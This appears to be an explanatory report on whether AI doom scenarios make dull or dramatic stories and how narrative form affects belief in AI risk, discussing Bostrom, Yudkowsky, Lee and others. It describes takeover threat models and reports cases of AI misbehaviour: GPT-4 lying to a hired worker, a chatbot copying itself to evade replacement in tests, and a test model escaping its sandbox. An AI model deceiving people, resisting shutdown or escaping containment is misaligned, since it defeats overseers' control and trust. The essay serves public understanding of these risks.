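# Are AI doom scenarios boring? How the form of a story shapes belief in AI risk

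## What people mean when they call AI doom boring

"AI doom" is the informal name for the prospect that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades about how likely that is. A smaller argument is about what kind of story it makes. Some people find the prospect boring, while others suspect that people believe in it because it is exciting. The argument matters because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so anyone judging the odds has to rely largely on descriptions, and the form of a description may affect the judgement.

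Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls AI doom "a rather dull final" in *3 Endings More Poetic Than AI Wiping Us Out*. He means the standard version, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) turns out to have goals that conflict with ours and wipes us out. He offers three replacements. In the Big Eclipse, AI surpasses people at every ability and craft, and people, who took their identity from being above all other species, have to ask what is left of that identity. Romero draws on Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who has said that such systems make him feel "extremely inferior". In the Big Brag, AI takes over science and gives people the answers they always wanted, but they find they cannot understand them. In the Big Fork, which comes from the film *Her*, the AI loses interest in Earth and leaves people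 behind, still mortal.

Everyone survives all three. Somebody remains to feel the loss, which is probably most of what makes these endings better stories than extinction.

Romero describes his purpose as literary, "parodic even", so it would be unfair to read him as a forecaster. He also objects to the certainty of some predictions. Physicists hold several theories of how the universe will end and admit they don't know which is right, and he finds it odd that some people speak of AI doom with far more confidence. That objection concerns evidence and would apply equally to a thrilling ending, whereas the dullness of a scenario has no bearing on whether it will happen.

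Taylor Owen, who hosts the Canadian technology podcast *Machines Like Us* for The Globe and Mail, raised a different kind of boredom, the public's loss of interest, in a 24 March 2026 episode called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* The episode's introduction describes how, a few years earlier, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development and famous researchers toured the world warning of extinction. Then, according to the introduction, "we moved on", and people began using AI for work, for school and to plan birthday parties. Owen's guest, Nate Soares, was still warning about extinction, and had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky the year before.

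Romero finds the ending dull, while Owen is describing an audience that has lost interest. Other writers use "boring" to describe how a catastrophe might come about. A scenario can be boring in one of these ways and gripping in another.

### A poor plot, an undramatic cause, a stale topic

A catastrophe makes a poor plot when it gives the human characters nothing to do. The best-known example is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the field's most prominent pessimist. In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These copy themselves, spread around the world on the wind, hide in human bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a vastly superior intelligence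 could do. Losing to such an intelligence, he writes, looks at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

The victims get no warning and cannot resist, so the story ends before anyone in it knows it has begun, though the cause is spectacular. A writer for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls the scenario "particularly dramatic" because the attack could come without warning and nobody could stop it. The writer doubts the scenario, however, because an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. If so, the AI would have to wait and prepare, which would give people a chance to act and give the story a middle. Yudkowsky already addresses this objection by assuming that the AI makes itself independent of human infrastructure before it strikes.

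Doom can also be boring in the sense that its cause is undramatic. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) named this sense in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They argue that researchers have concentrated on single spectacular events, such as nuclear war or a misaligned superintelligence, and have neglected weak institutions, public distrust and accidents in complicated systems, which could lead to the same end through a longer chain of events. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chimpanzees as an analogy. Humans have killed about 80% of them in a century "in really boring ways", mostly habitat destruction, poaching and disease, without trying to and even though human law forbids killing them.

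Whether such a slow decline counts as the same kind of disaster depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. A world where everyone survives but humanity can never regain control of its future would therefore qualify.

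Some definitions of existential catastrophe leave less room for dull causes. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event and says that an existential one must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh objects that smaller harms could build up until society can no longer recover from a shock, and that defining catastrophe as one abrupt event draws attention away from that possibility.

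In this report, a sudden takeover is a scenario in which one or more AI systems seize control from humans quickly and decisively. An undramatic pathway is a route to existential catastrophe with no single villain, battle or turning point. The undramatic pathway researchers discuss most is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them.

An AI disaster can have an undramatic cause and still make a good story. *Slopworld 2035*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines fiction with analysis. Its AI is dumber than people, and humanity is brought down by hype, overconfidence, greed and contempt for expertise. The writer dismisses most stories of superintelligent takeover and adds that this scenario probably won't happen either. Still, novelists have always written about greed and overconfidence, and the story shows people making bad decisions, which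 Yudkowsky's one-second ending cannot do.

People also call AI doom boring because they have heard it before, though those who make this complaint disagree about how much the topic is discussed. Owen's episode was about silence on the subject. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, from the autumn of the same year, complains that the industry has inundated everyone with it for years, and most of all in the month or so before the article. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI extinction, Valentine (2025) borrows a friend's comparison of the talk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine accepts that AI itself has advanced, but thinks the talk about the threat keeps repeating, with the machine always just around the corner.

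Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, thinks the subject never interested most people. He likens Britain's AI alarm to a sermon of 1014 in which Archbishop Wulfstan told the English that the world was nearing its end. Robbins argues that such visions were largely for the elite, while ordinary people dealt with whichever warlord had most recently arrived in their village.

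His timing was awkward, because twelve days earlier, on 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a thread of seven posts accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views, 28 times the figure for an earlier and much-discussed resignation from OpenAI. Coxon's warning was old, but it now came from a named insider who had just given up his job over it, and a stale topic became gripping overnight. Views are a weak measure, since they count how often a post appeared on a screen and not what readers made of it, but 169 million is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has stopped listening.

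### What each sense predicts

Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the habit of judging a future by how well it would work as a story. If the most likely catastrophe would make a poor story, people with this bias would underestimate its likelihood. They would picture a war with robots instead, find it far-fetched, and conclude that they had dealt with the risk.

The worry about undramatic causes leads to a different prediction, that drama makes people believe a scenario more than the evidence justifies, so they overrate sudden takeover relative to undramatic pathways. This prediction draws on two psychological ideas. Vividness is how concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture a description is. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. There are no real examples of AI catastrophe, so people may draw on films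 and written scenarios instead, and these are full of takeovers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a criticism of this kind in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI.

Writers can make a scenario more vivid without changing its content. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeover, in an engaging style. Its credit line, which the hosts of the sceptical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 read out with some relish, assigns the "fun parts" to Alexander and the "boring parts" to the forecasters. Writers also make some possible futures more vivid than others. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares several that the same group has published. The extinction ending has biological weapons and drones hunting the survivors. The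 hopeful ending has a champagne party on the eve of superintelligence. "Plan S", in which the world stops building the technology and life goes on much as before, gets a few short paragraphs. The group's stated reason for not favouring Plan S is that it is unrealistic, but Wennerberg suspects that its lack of luridness also counts against it.

Both predictions assume that a good story raises the probability people give to an event. They disagree about which catastrophe is the likely one that people underestimate. If vivid telling has little effect on probability estimates, both predictions are in doubt. They are also hard to test, because nobody knows the true probability of any AI catastrophe and so nobody can show directly that the public's estimate is too high or too low. But an experimenter can describe the same event in different ways and see whether people's estimates change.

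If AI doom is boring because it is stale, messages about extinction won't hold the attention of people who have heard about it too often, however well or badly the story is told. That could be true even if vividness has no effect on belief. The response to Coxon already counts against the strongest version of this claim, that nobody will listen any more. Testing a more careful version, that attention spikes and then fades, would require measuring attention over months.

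These three predictions are the yardstick for the experiments, forecasts and polls that follow.

### Probability, worry, salience and support for action

"Taking AI risk seriously" can mean at least four things, and a story may change one without changing the others. Perceived probability is how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Worry is how much the prospect troubles them. Salience is how important they consider the issue compared with others. Support for action is what they want governments or companies to do about it.

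The mismatch between the odds people give and the worry they show is most visible among the experts. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. To Wennerberg the remark reads like "a fun little factoid". Someone who believed such odds, he argues, ought to be going out of his mind, and the flat delivery is one reason outsiders doubt that the researchers mean it. He thinks they have trained themselves to keep a cool head. Hubinger may well be frightened, since tone is poor evidence of feeling. But readers have only the tone to go by, and a high probability stated in clinical prose may leave them unmoved.

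People also express worry about AI more readily than they bring it up themselves. Robbins points out that surveys tend to get a response when they raise the dangers of AI first, but the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks Britons to name the country's problems without prompting, had not featured the topic until the time he was writing. A person can be sincerely alarmed when a pollster brings up extinction and not think of it again for a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks the extinction story gets too much attention. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), written after Coxon had told a television audience that the species might not be here in five years, he objects that constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse when AI is already doing harm.

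Supporting action is yet another step. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had alarmed people without telling them what to do. People can also agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei, the head of the company Coxon had just left, said he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him", and then, as paddo notes, published a plan to keep building.

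## The view that the likeliest catastrophe makes a poor story

Bostrom introduced good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might die out or ruin its prospects. He discusses it in a single paragraph near the end, under the heading "Psychological biases?". He supposes that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from television, films and novels, because these supply much of what they hear about the future. Writers choose futures that entertain, so audiences would mistake their familiarity with those futures for realism and overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make a good story.

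Bostrom asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He writes that this ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes beat back monsters or robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Someone who has watched dozens of invasions fail, and has never watched a sudden extinction, may conclude that the extinction is too far-fetched to take seriously. Bostrom advises anyone who suspects this bias to assign more probability to boring hypotheses and less to interesting, dramatic ones. He says this would shift probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to sell as a story, and might also raise the probability of existential risks as a group.

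"Boring" in that passage means sudden. Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never reach an advanced technological future), shrieks (they reach a narrow and undesirable version of it) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what we value). He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang. He gave significant probability to one whimper, in which evolution erodes human values, but he argued for it without appealing to story bias. His paragraph on films therefore offers little support for claims about slow catastrophes.

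Bostrom lists AI among the bangs. In his example, people ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In a footnote, he considers the version familiar from films, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human intelligence, and calls its probability "extremely small". Yudkowsky makes the same point in a TED talk, published on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He does not expect "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes", which he says would at least make a fun movie. He expects something smarter than us to find a quick and reliable way of killing us and use it. He compares this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. He can't predict its moves, which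 a screenwriter would need, but he can predict that it will win.

### Films as false precedents

Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's film example in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He thinks it isn't enough to start from a film and discount the dramatic parts, as someone who accepts Bostrom's advice might. A forecaster can spread probability over many possibilities and admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one thing at every step. He wrote a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%, with the remaining 5% going to outcomes too minor to list.

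He measures the evidence needed to pick out one plot in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. If a plot as detailed as that of *The Matrix* is a 100-bit claim, it is one candidate among 2^100, or about 10^30. Narrowing those to a shortlist of four takes 98 bits of evidence, and choosing among the four takes only two more. Somebody who opens a conversation about AI by asking whether machines will put people in capsules has therefore skipped the step that requires nearly all the evidence. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any highly detailed plot.

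Yudkowsky concedes that few viewers literally believe such films, since people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. He thinks they treat a film as a precedent, as if its events had happened once on a planet much like Earth and might happen again. He caught himself doing this in an argument about whether brain implants would make people more intelligent. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced hardware and didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing as if the character were real.

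These are anecdotes, and they establish that people sometimes reason this way. How far it moves their probabilities is another question.

### A disaster nobody remembers

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites experimental evidence, including research on the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely tracked the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that newspaper coverage caused the errors but doesn't prove it, since editors and readers may share the same interest in murder.

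Experience also misleads people about large disasters. People refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Kates, a researcher whom Yudkowsky quotes, suggested that managers on flood plains treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they need to worry about. People who judge risk this way will hardly consider extinction, because humanity has never experienced it. The nearest case, which Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote, is the eruption of Toba about 75,000 years ago. It may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing, so nobody remembers it.

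A longer memory would not help much. Bostrom points out that even if life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, anyone able to look back on their planet's history must live on one of the exceptions. So people would see a past without extinction whether the danger had been high or low.

Extinction is also hard to narrate because it could happen in so many ways. Yudkowsky calls a prediction of the form "This, or this, or possibly that" an "unpoetic-sounding prophecy", and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one item on such a list will happen. If there were seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens would be about 52% (1 − 0.9^7), but a novelist who chose any one of them would be writing about something unlikely.

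Yudkowsky also suspects that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films. He writes that people who would be deeply offended by a proposal to destroy Paris will discuss human extinction "with perfect calm", as if the choice between a happy and a sad ending were a matter of taste. He admits that this is only his own observation.

This worry dates back to at least the 1890s. In *The Extinction Of Man*, an essay in his 1897 collection *Certain Personal Matters*, H. G. Wells complained that if "some poor story-writing man" put human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme impossible. *The Early Science Journalism of H.G. Wells* (Hughes and Philmus, 1973) traces an earlier version of the essay to the *Pall Mall Gazette* of 25 September 1894.

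Wells supports Bostrom's argument less than he seems to. His candidates for ending the human race were giant land crabs, octopuses that come ashore and eat holidaymakers, the migratory ants of Central Africa, and a plague that kills everybody. Most of these would make good films, but he still expected reviewers to reject the theme. He explained that a world devoured by ants seems incredible "simply because it is not within our experience", which is closer to Yudkowsky's point about memory.

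### Correcting for the stories nobody tells

Readers who judge the risk of catastrophes from stories could greatly underestimate the dull ones. Suppose there are 100 equally likely catastrophes, 50 dull and 50 dramatic, and writers turn all the dramatic ones into stories but only 5 of the dull ones. About 91% of the stories (50 out of 55) are then dramatic. A reader who treats them as a fair sample would put the chance that a catastrophe is dull at about 9%, when it is actually 50%.

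To correct the error, the reader divides the number of stories of each kind by that kind's telling rate, the fraction of such catastrophes that writers turn into stories. This gives 50 ÷ 1 = 50 for the dramatic kind and 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 for the dull kind, which are equal, as they should be.

In general, the odds of dramatic to dull among stories equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two telling rates, so the reader has to know that ratio to work backwards. The same shelf of 55 stories supports very different conclusions depending on what the reader assumes:

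| How many times likelier writers are to tell a dramatic catastrophe than a dull one | Share of catastrophes that are dull, after correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 91% |

Nobody has measured the ratio for existential catastrophes, but it can be measured for ordinary deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of those deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, while heart disease's was about a tenth of its share of deaths. The paper therefore gave homicide more than 400 times as much coverage per death as heart disease, far more than the tenfold ratio in the example. A reader who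 knew these rates could work out the true causes of death from the newspaper's coverage, but calculating the rates requires official death statistics, which already show the causes.

Extinction has no such statistics, and fiction is also a flawed sample because novelists, unlike reporters, don't need a real death to write about. Dividing by a telling rate gives the true figure only if the number of stories of each kind rises and falls with how likely that kind is. There are many novels about vampires, and dividing by any telling rate, however high, would still give an estimate above zero for the number of vampires. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the error, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the odds of catastrophe from fiction. Bostrom estimates those odds mainly by what he calls the direct way, which is to analyse each route to disaster and give it a probability. He treats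 psychological bias only as a possible reason to revise the result.

### Where the argument runs into trouble

Even a reader who knew the telling rates could use them only to divide the total probability of AI catastrophe between dull and dramatic kinds, not to estimate that total. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance and then raises the dull share from 9% to 50%. The chance of a dull catastrophe rises from about 0.2% to 1%, the chance of a dramatic one falls from about 1.8% to 1%, and the total stays at 2%. Someone who started at 40% could make the same correction and stay at 40%.

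Bostrom's suggestion that the total might rise needs an extra step, which his film example supplies. In that example, studios too often tell stories in which the heroes win. If audiences overrate last-minute rescues as a result, correcting the error moves probability from survival to extinction. Yudkowsky likewise lists films "where the world ends up being saved" among the possible reasons people do so little about existential risk. But the most boring hypothesis is that AI becomes a useful technology and nothing terrible happens, and studios have little interest in that story either. Anyone who follows Bostrom's advice consistently should also raise their credence in that hypothesis. Nobody knows which adjustment is larger, so Bostrom was right to write "possibly".

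Dullness is no evidence that a scenario is true, either. Bostrom left several dull scenarios off his list of bangs, including biodiversity loss, the build-up of air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility, because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. Yudkowsky writes in his chapter that a critic may call a novel about an asteroid strike naive or apocalyptic, but to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth one has to study astronomy, and "no amount of literary criticism can put a number on it". He makes the same complaint about the writer Joel Garreau, who seemed to find a slow rise in machine intelligence more mature and sophisticated than a sudden one. Yudkowsky replies that the speed of the rise is a technical question, not a matter of taste.

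The best defence of Bostrom is that his advice concerns the reader's intuitions. If a scenario feels far-fetched only because the reader has never seen it in a film, the reader should give that feeling no weight and look at the arguments. This advice is sound but modest, because someone who has already worked through the arguments has nothing left to correct.

People also disagree about which scenarios are boring. Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone drops dead at once is very close to Bostrom's unmade film, yet the AI Impacts writer called it "particularly dramatic", and Liu and colleagues reserve "boring" for slow institutional failure. Anyone can call the scenario they favour dull and claim that this makes it more probable. A defender could answer that dullness, in Bostrom's sense, depends on which stories writers produce, and a researcher could count those. The count might be less lopsided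 than Bostrom implies. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe a genre about the last human alive, going back to an 1805 novel by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville in which the population dwindles through infertility. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* followed in 1826, with a plague. Still, last-man novels differ from sudden extinction in leaving someone alive to tell the story.

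Fiction may also make people more likely to believe in AI danger in general. Many people first met the idea in *The Terminator* and might otherwise never have considered it. Beard and Torres accept Bostrom's point about good stories, but they say speculative fiction has drawn scientific and public attention to long-term dangers and has had a strong personal influence on many scholars in the field. If they are right, audiences could overestimate the overall risk of AI catastrophe while underestimating the risk of the dull kind. Critics such as Lee suspect that the forecasters have borrowed from films too.

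Defenders of the good-story view can reply that films make people believe in the wrong danger. Yudkowsky argues that someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures a long struggle against robot armies and asks who will win. Such a person may fear AI but still expect to see the threat coming and have time to fight it. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that a fear of robot wars doesn't spread into a general fear of AI, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had data on that. Psychologists had tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, but Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that there were not yet any experimental studies of the psychology of existential risk.

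## The view that AI doom borrows its plot from films

Bostrom worried that films make the most likely catastrophe hard to believe. Some critics think films and novels are a large part of why people, including forecasters, believe in an AI catastrophe at all, but their complaints differ. Timothy B. Lee, in his essay for Understanding AI, thinks the plots are implausible. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, treats the fear as a clue to human psychology. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the AI industry imposed the story on everyone else. Only Lee's complaint, if correct, is a direct reason to think a catastrophe less likely, because a fear can be justified even if it reveals a lot about the people who have it and makes money for somebody.

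### Lee's film conventions

Lee, writing in summer 2024, starts with *The Imitation Game*, a film about the codebreaker Alan Turing. In the film, Turing realises in a bar that German messages repeat stock phrases, runs back to his machine and breaks the code in under three minutes. A team of about six seems to design, build and operate the machine. In reality, cryptographers already knew the trick, and Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their methods. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and hundreds of women operated the machines.

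Lee objects that AI doom scenarios simplify events the way films do. But he thinks it silly to dismiss them as science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

One convention is the moment that changes everything, as when Neo takes the red pill in *The Matrix*. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it comes when an AI becomes able to redesign itself and reaches superintelligence in "minutes, hours, or days". Lee replies that AI was already helping to improve AI, and no such moment had occurred. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 model, he counted more than 30 places where Llama-based models had filtered or generated training data. He expects AI to keep improving this way, and compares it to aviation, where years of difficult work came both before and after the Wright brothers' flight of 1903.

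Films also have few characters, and Bostrom's AI can design its successor alone. But Lee counted 736 people in the credits and acknowledgements for Llama 3.1, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. Meta's human workforce had grown while AI took on more of the work.

Another film convention is the hero or villain with unique powers. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to become a "singleton", a single entity that controls the world. Lee points out that AI companies run many copies of a model and sell access to them. A person playing alone will lose to the best chess program but has a fair chance with a chess program of her own. Lee expects AI assistants to protect people from hostile AI in the same way.

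Lee thinks films also mislead people by giving machines human personalities, like HAL in *2001*. The software that drives Waymo's cars can swerve around an obstacle, but it doesn't choose its customers or set its prices, and its memory resets after every ride. The last film convention he discusses is the genius nobody understands. If people couldn't understand an AI's plans, letting them veto those plans would only make things worse. But Turing had to explain his machine to his superiors and make it simple enough for others to run. Lee expects AI to explain itself too, and to leave the large decisions to humans.

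The history is accurate, but it covers how technologies arrive more than what they do afterwards. It took thousands of people years to break the German codes, but they succeeded, and an AI with 736 contributors could be as dangerous as one built by a lone inventor. One reader replied to Lee that self-improvement takes over only after machines have replaced the last few human bottlenecks. If so, a growing staff in 2024 is little evidence of what follows. The same reader argued that companies and armies that leave decisions to AI will beat those that wait for a human. Lee answers that a passenger can choose the destination without approving every turn. That works for taxis but is less reassuring for a war in which the target itself must be chosen within seconds.

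Lee also concedes that some scenarios don't follow Bostrom's plot. Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who write about AI risk, imagine billions of AI systems gradually becoming richer and more powerful than people. That story has no sudden jump and no singleton, so Lee's reply relies on his claim that AI systems aren't like people and don't pursue long-term goals of their own.

This part of the essay is the most out of date. Chatbots now keep memories between conversations, and AI agents finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they sell, which weakens the chess argument, because the public's AI may not match the strongest one. But Lee was right about programming. He thought AI might write 80% or more of the code for new models within a few years, and it now writes most of the code at the leading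 laboratories.

Lee also imagined a science chatbot offering to hack into somebody else's data centre to speed up an experiment, and saw no reason why anyone would give it that power. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly sealed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the engineers. They had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left open a route to the internet. Lee had assumed that somebody would have to decide to give a model that power, but nobody had done so here.

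### One long chain or several routes

A detailed plot has another weakness, whether or not it resembles a film. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term can't exceed 1, so a conjunction (a claim that several things all happen) can never be more probable than any of its parts. Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones. The whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Someone who finds every step convincing may still believe the story far too readily, a mistake related to the conjunction fallacy.

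The result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. At 90% a step the result is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. A sceptic can also lower the result without new evidence by splitting one step into three and giving each part 80%. If 80% was right for the original step, the three parts should get about 93% each.

Missing steps cause the opposite error. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor describes how predictions of technological doom reach the public. Careful thinkers first describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of it happening soon, with their assumptions marked. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the picture without the assumptions. Landau-Taylor advises insisting on an argument that covers every step.

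The main reply, which relies on Yudkowsky's point about lists of dangers, is that 11% is the probability of one particular story, and other routes add to the total. Five independent routes at 5% each give about a 23% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^5). But this figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the same conditions would produce all five or none, the total is only 5%.

Many disputes involve a mixture of the two structures. Take the ten-step story again and add four others of the same length, with each step still at 80%:

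| How the stories relate | Chance that at least one comes true |
|---|---|
| Only one story is possible | 11% |
| Five stories, fully independent | 43% |
| Five stories that share their first five steps | 28% |

In the last row, the shared steps might include somebody building a superintelligence and failing to control its goals. The chance of all five shared steps happening is 33%, so the total can't exceed 33%, however many endings there are. Ruling out one ending, such as the one with the drones, lowers the total only from 28% to 26%, whereas doubt about a shared step lowers the probability of every story. Lee's argument against a sudden jump to superintelligence therefore matters a lot if every route requires that jump, but little if Karnofsky's and Hendrycks's slower route is real.

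In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, supported that conclusion with three parallel lines of argument, so if one failed he would still have the other two. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, relied on a single chain of nested arguments. Across the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47).

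Adding a premise to the pessimists' argument doesn't necessarily weaken it much, the way adding an event to a plot makes the plot less likely, because a premise can be almost certain. One of Yampolskiy's premises, for example, is that perpetual motion machines are impossible. He thinks safety is the outcome that needs a long run of things going right, because the software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more. Even a 1% chance of disaster each year leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 years.

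So each side can describe the other's hopes or fears as a long chain in which every step has to happen. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AIs could recover from a failure. Lee asked much the same questions, which no one can answer by multiplying probabilities.

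### The charisma of Skynet

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, ask why some dangers attract much more attention than others. They compare extinction threats to endangered animals. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat. In this comparison, Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is a tiger and climate change is a mole-rat. The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", and Agar and Vilaça fear that Skynet takes up too much of it.

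They separate intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, from extrinsic causes, which are everything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a Cordyceps fungus nearly wipes out humanity, may frighten people, but it is an extrinsic cause. No known Cordyceps species infects fish, amphibians or mammals, so a paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause. They count ChatGPT as an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, and suspect that films account for some of the rest of the increase in worry.

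The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show whether people worry too much. Agar and Vilaça would need to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and they say they don't. An extrinsic cause can also push worry in the right direction. Agar and Vilaça accept a referee's suggestion that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film with a scientifically absurd instant ice age, helped raise concern about climate change. They also have no data showing that people who came to fear AI then worried less about the climate.

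Their description of the technology is out of date. In March 2025 they wrote that a Skynet would have to be vastly different from the language models "currently writing student essays". By their own definition, the advances since then are intrinsic causes for more worry, though those advances don't show how much more worry is justified.

### Machines that want things

Quanta Magazine's essay examines two anecdotes that frightened large audiences. In one, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told repeatedly, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him by claiming to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire somebody. They gave it an account on the hiring site, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and they prompted it when it lost track. The model came up with the excuse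 itself, though the writer argues that such a model is built to produce plausible excuses. OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and the help.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. He took this to mean that it really didn't want people to shut it down. Transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, show that the testers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then given it an email that announced the shutdown and explained how it might copy itself.

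The essay concludes that people are more afraid of a machine that wants something than of one that knows a lot, and that they imagine desires in chatbots because chatbots use language. Mitchell points out that nobody expects Sora, a video generator, to plot against its shutdown. Parra-Orlandoni (2026) similarly complains that films have taught people to watch for the day the machine "wakes up" when they should be watching what it does.

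Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it must survive to achieve whatever goal people give it. Mitchell answered that people don't behave like that, since someone you send for coffee doesn't start by accumulating the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it maintains itself.

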